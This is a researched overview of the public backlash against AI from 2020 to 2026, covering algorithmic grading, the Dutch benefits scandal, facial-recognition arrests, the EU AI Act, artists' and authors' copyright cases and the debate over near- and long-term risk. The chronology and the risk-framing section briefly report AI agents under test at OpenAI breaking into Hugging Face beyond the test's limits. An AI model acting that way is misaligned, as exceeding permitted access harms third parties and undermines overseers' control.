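# Public backlash against AI and its effect on governance priorities

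## The backlash and the two groups of AI risk in dispute

The public backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is organized or widely voiced opposition to AI systems, to particular uses of them, or to the data centers that run them. It began around 2020 as separate disputes. British school-leavers objected to an algorithm that graded them, and Dutch parents objected to a system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of benefit fraud. Artists and authors objected to the use of their work as training material, and residents of American towns objected to data centers that use local power and water. By November 2026, data centers had become an issue in the US midterm elections. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists moratoriums (temporary bans) on building data centers in San Francisco, Hamilton, Ontario, New York State and Thailand, along with street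 protests in India, the United Kingdom and France.

Most of this opposition concerns present-day harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as wrongful decisions, unlicensed use of creative work, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) and pollution near data centers. Longer-term risks are large-scale dangers from more capable AI, including loss of human control and human extinction. Governance priorities are the AI problems to which lawmakers, regulators and funders devote their limited time, money and political effort. Researchers and campaigners disagree about whether pressure over present-day harms diverts these resources from longer-term risks or gives politicians a reason to deal with those risks too. They also disagree about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting.

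### Backlash, concern and criticism

Concern expressed in a poll becomes backlash only when it puts pressure on officials. That depends on the issue's salience, which is how much it weighs with people when they vote or act, as distinct from what they think of it. An opinion can be widespread without being salient. Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reports a poll of voters at the 2026 midterms in which about three-quarters opposed a new data center in their community, while about one-quarter called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress.

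Even the issue's apparent salience depends on which answers are counted. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Several news outlets added the two together and reported 56 percent. The same poll can therefore be used to claim that a minority of voters cared a great deal or that a majority cared somewhat. Both claims rely on voters' own accounts of their motives.

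*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to distinguish expert criticism from backlash. It collects 43 cases of people contesting AI, including a case only if identifiable people took concrete action and made a specific demand of an identifiable company, agency or authority. It excludes manifestos, scholarly critiques and general online argument. By this test, a lawsuit against a police department that relied on facial recognition software is contestation, while a paper about the software's errors is criticism. Backlash is a somewhat broader category because it also includes opposition with no single addressee, such as students booing mentions of AI at their graduation ceremonies in 2026. The 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs is a borderline case because many of its signatories were researchers, but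 the paper counts it as contestation because it made a demand of the laboratories.

Luccioni and LaCroix doubt that the protesters always know what they are against. Placards at the demonstrations show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use, and the word "AI" can refer to a statistical method, a product, a data center or a machine that nobody has built. They compare the mood to a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public alarm that settles on a convenient villain and far exceeds the actual harm. The comparison fits the placards better than the lawsuits, since in most of the cases that Pi and colleagues gathered, the people complaining could name the grading formula, training data or construction project at issue. Luccioni and LaCroix concede much of this. They describe moratoriums, strikes and copyright suits as reactions to real material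 conflicts, and mainly criticize how companies and the press talk about AI.

### Chronology, 2020 to 2026

- **2020:** British students force the withdrawal of an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, on which university places depend.
- **January 2021:** The Dutch cabinet resigns after the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud.
- **August 2022:** An image from the generator Midjourney wins an art prize at the Colorado State Fair, to an angry response online.
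- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the letter asking for a pause of at least six months.
- **May 2023:** Hundreds of experts and company heads sign a one-sentence statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **May to November 2023:** Hollywood's writers, then its actors, strike, with limits on AI among their demands.
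- **January 2024:** Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the platform X, and US senators introduce a bill to let victims sue.
- **May 2025:** The Take It Down Act, a US federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, takes in AI-made ones.
- **August 2025:** Supporters of the industry launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates), with more than $100 million, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.
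- **September 2025:** The AI company Anthropic agrees to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books.
- **January 2026:** Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily block the chatbot Grok after users have it undress people in photographs.
- **July 2026:** AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) under test at OpenAI break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
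- **By November 2026:** More than 500 US jurisdictions have approved moratoriums or bans on data centers, by the count in Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser*.
- **November 2026:** Democrats take control of Congress, and local voters approve data center restrictions in 44 of the 45 referendums with complete counts that the Associated Press cites.
- **December 2026:** Lawmakers in Washington and many states are drafting rules, and Anthropic's chief executive calls a halt to AI development infeasible while asking for a slower pace, as Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) reports.

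### From a harm to a rule

Many of these episodes followed a common path. After a harm became visible, someone with legal standing or a large group of people objected. The objection then led to consequences for whoever was responsible, through a court, a contract, a permit or a vote. Officials or companies responded, sometimes with a new rule and sometimes by doing as little as they could.

Opposition can fail at any stage, but Pi and colleagues show where it tends to fail. People usually won some remedy when they could trace a well-documented harm to a particular decision, but they struggled when the harm was spread across many decisions. For example, job applicants who accuse the software firm Workday of discriminatory screening have to deal with thousands of rejections from many employers that each used the tool in their own hiring. Their case remains unresolved.

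Whether a complaint about AI gets results depends as much on the channel for pursuing it as on the harm itself. Authors who sued Anthropic under US copyright law obtained money and a change in its practice. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police forces, over equally well-documented harms. Clearview has largely avoided paying by arguing that it has no presence in Europe for the authorities to reach.

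Winning in court may also settle less than it appears to. When people in Idaho challenged cuts to their support under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, the state called its budgeting formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs argued instead that the state had denied them any fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement for the formula. Fourteen years into the dispute, the state had still not fully put it in place. The British government, by contrast, dropped the A-level algorithm within the year, which it could do easily because it already had another way of awarding grades.

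This path suits present-day harms much better than longer-term risks. Someone who fears that a future system will escape human control has no injured plaintiff to put before a judge. Pi and colleagues explain the pause letter's failure similarly: it drew enormous publicity, but the harm lay in the future and the demand went against the commercial direction of a whole industry. They chose their 43 cases for variety and from public records, so the cases can't be used to estimate success rates. Campaigns against harms that have yet to happen can also succeed. Residents in Indiana and Missouri blocked data centers before anyone built them, and protests by Google employees ended the company's work on Project Maven, a US military AI program. The residents could fight local permit decisions and Google needed its employees' labor, but the signatories of the pause letter had no comparable leverage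 over the laboratories.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Academics were sorting AI problems into "near-term" and "long-term" well before the backlash grew. Near-term problems typically included biased algorithms, data privacy and self-driving car accidents, while long-term problems involved machines with human-level or superhuman intelligence. The labels came to describe people as well. In 2018, the researcher Seth Baum distinguished "presentists", who want attention on existing AI, from "futurists", who want attention on radically more powerful AI.

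Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how writers used the two labels and found them inconsistent, sometimes within one definition. One widely used guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the technology is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four questions that the labels mix up:

- **Capabilities:** does the work concern current systems, or much more advanced ones?
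- **Impacts:** does it concern immediate effects on society, or effects much further into the future?
- **Certainty:** are the problems well understood, or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it take in effects at every scale, or give priority to very large ones?

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. Capabilities and impacts both concern time and are easy to confuse. Certainty and extremity have more to do with why a person picks a problem. The computer scientist Andrew Ng appealed to certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Funders who prioritize advanced AI tend to appeal to extremity, arguing that they should favor whatever would affect the most people most deeply.

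Two cases from opposite ends of the debate come out as follows.

| Dimension | Wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition match | Loss of control of an advanced system |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Software that police already use | More capable systems than today's; researchers dispute how much more |
| Impacts | Immediate for the person arrested; a legal record or fear of the police may last for years | Possibly permanent |
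| Certainty | Documented, with known victims | No case on a catastrophic scale; experts disagree on the odds |
| Extremity | Grave for one person at a time | Up to human extinction |

The two cases differ on every row, which helps explain why two labels seemed enough, but the entries are less clear-cut than they look. After a faulty match, Detroit police wrongly accused a Black woman who was eight months pregnant. No one doubts that this happened, but the police chief blamed "poor investigative work" and not the software, so the cause is disputed even though the harm is certain. Entries can also change over time. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no catastrophe, but it involved existing agents that had acted outside the limits of a test, which moves the right-hand column's entries for capabilities and certainty some way toward the present. Luccioni and LaCroix disagree, and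 see the break-in as an ordinary corporate security failure at OpenAI that talk of "rogue" agents helps to excuse.

Many problems fit neither the near-term nor the long-term group. For example, a system already in use could entrench an inequality for generations, a problem that is near-term by capability and long-term by impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected this area, but they had a stake in that claim because they placed their own work there.

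The labels also led people to answer arguments that nobody had made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey, in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon, against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that such AI could threaten human existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about whether work on the problem was already important and feasible, and that the dispute over timing obscured this disagreement.

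Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to the terms "near term" and "long term". They argue that "near term" is inaccurate because discrimination and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and that it can belittle people who work on these problems by implying that they are short-sighted. "Long term" can flatter the people who use it by implying that they are farsighted, and it may also be inaccurate, since failures to control AI could do serious harm within a decade. Bristow and colleagues also object to reserving the word "safety" for extinction risks, because a biased policing tool threatens the safety of the people it misidentifies.

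Bristow and colleagues also call the picture of two hostile camps a caricature, arguing that the two sides overlap and that each disagrees internally. In the stereotype, one side cares about injustice and sees only hype in recent progress, while the other cares about extinction and sees only a technical puzzle. They add that this picture leaves out security specialists, open-source developers, regulators and most of the world outside the rich countries. Many people on both sides want stronger regulation, distrust the companies, and worry that design flaws will become harder to reverse.

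They believe that only a minority rejects bridge-building, but they offer no count. They also withhold some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every account of the quarrel. They acknowledge that not all the differences come from misunderstanding. People close to the extinction-focused stereotype think that if development continues, someone will eventually build agents beyond human control, while those close to the other stereotype think this is negligibly likely, or impossible, in the foreseeable future. The research agendas also reflect different values. One aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and the other puts those who already carry the heaviest burdens first, so two people who agreed on the odds of catastrophe could still divide a budget differently.

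## Protests over automated decisions and facial recognition

The disputes over A-levels, Dutch benefits and facial recognition in US policing all concerned public bodies that used software to judge individuals. England's exam regulator, the Dutch tax authority and the Detroit police all eventually conceded. The students waited four days, but some Dutch parents are still waiting for full compensation.

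### The A-level algorithm

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. Ministers asked the regulator, Ofqual, to have exam boards calculate grades instead, and to keep the national spread of grades similar to other years.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method, which had three main steps:

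1. Teachers submitted the grade that each student would most likely have achieved in each subject, and ranked the students within each grade.
2. For each school and subject, a model predicted how many students would get each grade. It used the school's past results in that subject, adjusted for how well the new students had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors.
3. Exam boards handed out the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

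In larger classes, the model therefore used the teacher's ranking of students but ignored the teacher's grades. A brilliant student at a school where nobody had recently earned the top grade was unlikely to get it. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting current and past entries, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because statistical methods cannot predict reliably for so few people.

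Ofqual had a serious reason for overriding teachers. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest available, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent. Most teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would perform on a good day. Some schools were more optimistic than others, so accepting every teacher's grade would have penalized students with stricter teachers.

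When students received their results on 13 August, they learned that the model had lowered about 39 percent of teachers' grades, nearly all by one grade. Ofqual emphasized that 96.4 percent of final grades matched the teacher's grade or came within one grade of it. But one grade can decide a university place, and the remaining 3.6 percent amounted to over 25,000 grades, since England had more than 700,000 A-level entries that summer.

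Ofqual's own analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Critics pointed to the allowance for small classes, which are more common in private schools. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

Students demonstrated outside the Department for Education in London and chanted against the algorithm, while the legal campaign group Foxglove prepared a court challenge. Scotland had already abandoned a similar adjustment on 11 August. The government and Ofqual did the same on 17 August, according to the official guidance *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that students then received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

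The students got everything they demanded, but this led to the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the model had done roughly what ministers requested. It kept national results stable by tying students' grades to their school's past results.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Most of the Dutch parents didn't know that a model was scoring them, and they had no results day on which thousands of them could compare their outcomes.

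The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. Low-income families can receive up to 96 percent of the cost. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, adopted a "risk classification model" to pick out applications for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked from government papers and an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

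The tax authority built the model from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application points on several dozen risk factors and added them up to a risk score. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who could label the applicant a fraudster but could not see why the score was high. The family's payments stopped during the review.

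One of the factors in the model was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. The government told Amnesty International that this did not mean it used nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International rejected the distinction because a person's score still depended on whether they were Dutch. Officials also searched for applicants by nationality, separately from the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

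Much of the harm came from the rules applied after a family was flagged. A family could lose all the benefits it had already received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late contribution. Poorer parents owed more because they had received more. If the debt exceeded €3,000, the authority presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in installments. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep accusing people. Parents lost jobs and homes, and some marriages broke down.

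The scale of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal took years to become public. The National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and parents, lawyers, whistleblowers, journalists and a few members of parliament brought the affair to national attention in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election two months later and he returned to office.

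Anyone who felt wronged could apply for redress until the end of 2023. The Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), shows that 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025. The authorities had recognized 43,753 of them as victims, with an average award of about €40,400. About 60 percent of the victims received the minimum of €30,000. The budget for the whole redress operation is €11.3 billion, according to *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to the Dutch lower house.

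These figures do not measure the harm done by the model, because redress depends on how officials behaved, for example whether they stopped payments without looking at the individual case. The total may therefore include parents the model never flagged. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. Harsh rules would still have ruined families without it, though perhaps not the same families.

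Compensation for the parents is now disputed too. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC claimed that at least 20,000 parents had received it wrongly. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament that July, rejects the claim on the ground that old mailing records can show that the authority sent a letter but not how a parent responded. The minister responsible refused to reopen the cases. More than 20,000 parents had also applied for compensation beyond the basic award. The committee that assessed individual losses would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government is steering most of these parents toward standard sums and aims to finish by the end of 2027.

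### Facial recognition in US policing

Facial recognition software measures how similar two images of faces are. Unlocking a phone requires a one-to-one comparison between the person holding it and its owner. Police usually run a one-to-many search, which compares a photo of an unknown suspect with a large collection of photos and produces a list of similar faces. A false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

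Police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, for the 2018 theft of watches from a Shinola store in the city. Facial recognition software had matched an image from the store's surveillance footage to his driver's license photo. A security contractor who had seen only the footage then picked him out of a photo lineup. Police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for 30 hours, Metro Times reports. The case became public that June, while Americans were protesting the police killing of George Floyd.

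Williams sued in 2021 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* lists human failures as well as the faulty match. The complaint alleged that the detective omitted facts that would have shown the magistrate there were no proper grounds for a warrant. It also alleged that Detroit had no policy on facial recognition and no training for the officers who used it.

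Detroit agreed in June 2024 to pay $300,000 to settle with Williams, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a witness's choice from a lineup that directly followed one. The department must also train officers and review earlier cases in which the technology helped to obtain a warrant. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* calls these the strictest police rules on facial recognition in the country. However, the department kept the technology, and Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that Williams and the ACLU got only some of what they wanted.

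The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States as of March 2026. The count is a minimum because suspects often never learn that a facial recognition search led police to them. One of the nine, Porcha Woodruff, was pregnant when Detroit police wrongly accused her. She spent 11 hours in detention, although surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant.

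#### Error rates, then and now

Campaigners' best-known evidence on bias dates from 2018 and 2019. In 2018, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph had error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. They did not test face matching, so the figure does not indicate how often police searches go wrong.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face-matching programs in 2019, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, NIST often found 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. In one-to-many searches, false positives were most common for African American women. Some programs showed little or no difference between groups, so the bias was avoidable.

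Accuracy has improved greatly since then. With good photographs, leading programs now find the right person among 12 million police mugshots more than 99 percent of the time. One supplier says its latest version makes over 40 percent fewer errors on border photographs than the one it submitted for testing in 2025. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose one-to-one table was last updated in March 2025, still lists error rates by age, sex and race.

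High scores in these tests offer limited reassurance about a case like Williams's. NIST notes that failures to recognize a person depend strongly on image quality, and surveillance footage is often poor. Searching a larger collection also produces more false matches. If a program wrongly declares a match in one comparison in a million, a search through 12 million photographs would return about 12 innocent people, and the real culprit may not be in the collection at all.

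#### City bans and their erosion

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police from using facial recognition. Oakland, Boston and several other cities followed, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses in places open to the public. The bans covered even accurate software, because it would make it easier to follow people through a city.

Several of these restrictions did not last. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020 but relaxed it in July 2022, during a rise in violent crime, to let police search for suspects in serious cases. Officers then went beyond the relaxed rules by taking live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras, until the Washington Post exposed the arrangement in 2025. San Francisco police sometimes asked neighboring forces, which had no ban, to run searches for them.

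Virginia went from nearly banning police use of facial recognition to allowing it in about a year. A 2021 law required local police to get the legislature's approval before using the technology, and a 2022 law let them use programs that score at least 98 percent in NIST's accuracy tests. As the software improved, opponents who had relied on error rates lost part of their case, but the objection to constant surveillance applies just as much to software that makes no errors.

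### Who could complain, and to whom

The students, the Dutch parents and Williams could each show what had happened to them, and each faced a public body accountable to a court, a parliament or voters. The speed of the response depended on how many people discovered the harm at the same time. Hundreds of thousands of students received their results on one morning, and many of their parents voted. The Dutch families received separate letters over several years and could not find out what they had done wrong. Williams learned about the facial recognition search only because detectives let slip during questioning that a computer had picked him.

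Success against one agency often did not change how others behaved. While the benefits scandal was bringing down the Dutch cabinet, the agency that pays student grants was running its own fraud detection system. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) finds that this system was discriminatory. The system assigned risk by type of education, age and distance from the parental home, which put students with a migration background under suspicion more often, even though it did not use ethnicity as an input. The agency stopped using it only in 2023. In May 2026 a Dutch commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

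The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia still used algorithms to look for benefit fraud four years after the Dutch cabinet fell, and that local campaigners accused them of singling out certain groups. A general law could in principle cover all of these agencies before a scandal occurs at each one.

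### The EU AI Act's categories and their delay

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most ambitious attempt at such a law. It bans a short list of uses and labels a longer list "high-risk". Suppliers may sell high-risk systems if they manage the risks, check the quality of the data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act applies to the uses at issue in the three cases, and to two closely related ones, as follows.

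| Use | Treatment in the AI Act | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Grading students' work | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Granting, reducing or reclaiming essential public benefits | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Police searches for a face in recorded images | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Prohibited, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and terrorist threats | 2 February 2025 |
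| Building face databases by indiscriminate collection of images online | Prohibited | 2 February 2025 |

The scandals closely match the high-risk list, but the legislative record supports only a modest claim that they influenced it. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, said in a February 2020 policy paper that it would always count remote facial recognition as high-risk, four months before Williams's arrest became public. Grading and public benefits first appeared as full categories in the Commission's draft of April 2021, after the A-level protests and three months after the Dutch cabinet resigned, so those two scandals could have influenced the draft. But the Act's recitals, which set out its reasons, justify both categories by the power such systems have over people's lives, and mention none of the three cases.

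Campaigners may have had more effect on the later negotiations. In 2021 Amnesty International called for a binding human rights assessment before any public body uses an algorithm to make decisions. The Commission's draft did not require one, but the European Parliament added the requirement in 2023. The final Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems. Amnesty International also demanded a ban on nationality data in risk scoring. In *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva extend this demand to proxies for nationality. The Act does not include the ban. Parliament also voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but national governments insisted on the exceptions.

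The Act would not have settled all three disputes even if it had been in force. Britain had left the EU by 2020, and Ofqual's formula may have been too simple to meet the Act's definition of an AI system. A search like the one that led to Williams would remain legal in Europe, but at least two trained people would normally have to confirm the match separately, and police could not make a decision that harms someone based on the match alone. These safeguards address the weaknesses in the Detroit investigation more directly than a higher accuracy score would.

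Almost none of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in areas such as education and law enforcement, according to National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The duties for general-purpose models follow a separate timetable.

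The Omnibus weakened the Act in some respects, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that it also adds new prohibited uses and gives developers a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help them find disparities like those NIST measured. Until December 2027, though, the main protections for people whom a benefits office scores are still data protection and anti-discrimination law, both of which already applied when the Dutch tax authority was scoring parents by citizenship.

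## Artists' lawsuits, strikes and fear for jobs

Private companies had copied the work of artists and writers. The companies owed them no explanation and faced no voters, and there was no equivalent of an exam regulator or tax office to petition. But copyright owners could sue, and union members could strike. The lawsuits have so far produced one very large payment but no settled rule on training AI with copyrighted work. The strikes led to enforceable limits on AI, but only for work under union contracts.

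### How models learn from copied work

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, learn from captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion's developers took training images from LAION-5B, a public list of almost 6 billion links to captioned images on the web. During training, software downloads each picture and adds random noise to it. The model uses the noisy picture and its caption to estimate the added noise, and the software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the next estimate slightly better. After enough rounds, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture appears.

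Language models are trained in a similar way on text, by predicting the next word or part of a word in a passage. Developers value books for this training because they contain long stretches of edited prose. Both methods require developers to copy each work at least once, and many did so without asking permission.

A trained image model can sometimes reproduce images from its training data, even though it does not contain the original files. In 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on 350,000 of the images that appeared most often in its training data and recovered about 100 near-copies. Close copying was therefore rare, even among the images most likely to be copied.

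Most artists were more worried about imitation. By September 2022, users had put the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, into about 93,000 prompts, MIT Technology Review reported. Copyright protects particular works but not styles, so Rutkowski could sue over the copying of his paintings for training but not over a new picture in his style. The legal dispute therefore centers on training, even though much of the damage comes from what people do with the model afterward.

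Testifying to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, the concept artist Karla Ortiz summed up artists' demands as consent, credit and compensation. Nobody had asked the artists' permission, the generated images did not name them, and companies were charging for a tool that competed with them. At least one person in the industry agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*, which reports that Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, predicted in a January 2023 memo that millions of people would soon see scraping as theft.

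### From ArtStation to the courts

In December 2022, artists protested against AI images on ArtStation, a portfolio site popular with people who design games and films. They filled its front page with copies of a picture showing the letters "AI" struck through above the words "No to AI generated images". ArtStation continued to accept AI images but introduced a "NoAI" tag for works that developers should not train on. Artists had to add the tag themselves, and it did not affect works that developers had already copied.

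Ortiz and two other artists, Sarah Andersen and Kelly McKernan, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt on 13 January 2023. They accused the companies of training on billions of images without permission and of selling pictures "in the style of" living artists.

Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case at the first hearing, in October 2023. He dismissed the claims against Midjourney and DeviantArt, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt*. He also dismissed McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims because they had not registered their works, which US law requires before an owner can sue. Only Andersen's claim over training survived. Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* reports that Orrick doubted that every output of a model trained on copied images automatically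 infringes copyright.

After the artists rewrote their complaint, Orrick let them argue in August 2024 that the model is an unlawful copy because it contains their works in some altered form, the NYU Journal of Intellectual Property and Entertainment Law reports. He did not yet rule on whether they were right. European judges have disagreed on the question. In November 2025 an English court held that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because it stores no images, and a week later a Munich court held that song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized do count as copies.

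The American case has grown to eight named artists, including Rutkowski, and now also targets the video company Runway. At Andersen's request, the judge moved the hearing that could decide the case without a trial to 17 February 2027, more than four years after the artists sued (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies*, 2026).

Authors followed the artists to court in 2023. The comedian Sarah Silverman and other writers sued OpenAI and Meta that summer, and the Authors Guild, with novelists such as John Grisham, sued OpenAI in September. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December. According to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, the newspaper's complaint differs from the book authors' because it focuses on unfair competition, since people who get the news from a chatbot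 have less reason to visit the paper that reported it.

### The fair-use rulings

The developers' main defense is fair use, a rule in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors:

- **Purpose:** whether the copying is commercial, and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose.
- **Nature of the work:** creative works get more protection than factual ones.
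- **Amount:** how much the defendant took, and whether the purpose required it.
- **Market:** whether the use damages the market for the original or its value.

US trial courts issued three rulings on fair use in AI training in 2025.

| Case | Copied material | Decision | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, February 2025 | Summaries of legal points from the Westlaw research service | Not fair use | Models that generate new text or images |
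| Bartz v. Anthropic, 23 June 2025 | Books, partly bought and partly pirated | Training is fair use, and so is scanning purchased books; keeping a library of pirated books is not | What happens if a model's output copies a book |
| Kadrey v. Meta, 25 June 2025 | Pirated books | Fair use on the evidence these authors offered | Whether floods of AI-written books damage the market for human ones |

The two June rulings came from judges on the same federal court in California, who agreed that training is highly transformative but disagreed about competition from AI-generated works. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' fear of rival books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competitors. Judge Vince Chhabria, in the Meta case, rejected the comparison, reasoning that a model lets one person produce countless competing works in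 a fraction of the time.

In Chhabria's view, training "in many circumstances" would not be fair use, even if the output copied nothing. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had presented almost no evidence that its model was hurting their sales. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026), in *AI Copyright*, attributes their defeat to poor lawyering. Chhabria's theory, known as market dilution, is the closest copyright law comes to addressing artists' fear of losing their livelihood, and they would have to prove a loss across a whole market to use it.

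The Ross decision is the only one that an appeals court has reviewed. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, and used Westlaw's summaries to make about 25,000 training memos. The Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that Ross could have used the court opinions themselves, which are free to copy, but took the summaries because they were easier. The judges also found harm to a growing market in licenses for training data. That finding helps copyright owners in other cases, because a developer that pays one publisher for training data will struggle to claim that no such market exists.

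But Ross's product only returned passages from existing opinions. The court expressly distinguished it from generative AI, so the decision does not settle the book, art or newspaper cases, as Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* points out. Not all authors welcomed the ruling. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the judges for protecting the summaries at all and calls the ruling a disservice to fair use.

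### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic won the argument about training but still faced a trial over piracy because it had downloaded more than 7 million books from illegal online libraries. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed work. Before the trial began, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The settlement covers roughly 482,000 titles, for which the maximum damages would have been about $72 billion.

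Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors on 20 July 2026. It pays about $3,000 per book, roughly four times the legal minimum of $750. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that owners had claimed about 91 percent of the titles. Thubron's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* notes that the $3,000 is before legal fees and other costs, and authors divide it with their publishers. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files.

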